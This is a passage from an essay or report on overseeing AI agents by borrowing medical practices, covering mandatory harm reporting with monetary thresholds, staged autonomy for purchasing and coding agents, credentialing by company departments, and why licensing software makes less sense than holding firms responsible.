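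Mandatory reporting needs an agreed definition of serious harm and an agency to receive the reports. In medicine, the definition can start with deaths and injuries. For agents that handle money or data, legislators could define serious harm to include events such as a loss of at least $10,000, unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, or a false statement to a public authority. The monetary threshold should apply to total losses across all users, since an agent that overcharges a million people by one dollar each might never cause a large individual loss.

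Staged autonomy works well for purchasing because errors appear quickly and are often reversible. Suppose a company's agent places 20,000 orders a month, and the company will accept one wrong order in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent must place about 3,000 orders without a mistake to show that it meets this limit, which takes less than five days. Staff could check those orders in 50 hours, at one minute each. By comparison, the blood-pressure agent would need six months to complete its 30,000 dose changes.

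The same method is less reliable for a coding agent. Reviewers might approve 3,000 changes and miss a flaw that lets an intruder in a year later. The company should still release the agent in stages, but base them on both the agent's record and what a mistake could damage. After a month, the agent might change an internal test system on its own, while a person still approves every change to the payment software.

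Credentialing partly applies to AI agents outside medicine. A company's security or purchasing department can decide what an agent may do at the company, as a hospital decides what a surgeon may do. A person who uses a purchasing agent at home has no such department, so the agent's maker should set cautious limits by default.

Peer review and discipline are much harder to transfer outside medicine than record-keeping. Companies can require an agent to keep records as good as a physician's, but they often have no equivalent of the standard of care for judging its decisions. Two experienced programmers may disagree about whether a change was careless, and no board can settle the matter or suspend anyone's right to write code.

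Some fields outside medicine also license and discipline practitioners. An AI agent that bought shares, for example, would be doing work for which human brokers need a licence, owe legal duties to clients and can be barred from the industry. Regulators could judge the agent's trades by the standard that applies to a human broker. They would still have little reason to license the software itself, because suspension deters brokers by threatening their livelihood, and software has no livelihood. It would be simpler to hold the brokerage firm responsible, because it already has a licence that regulators can take away.
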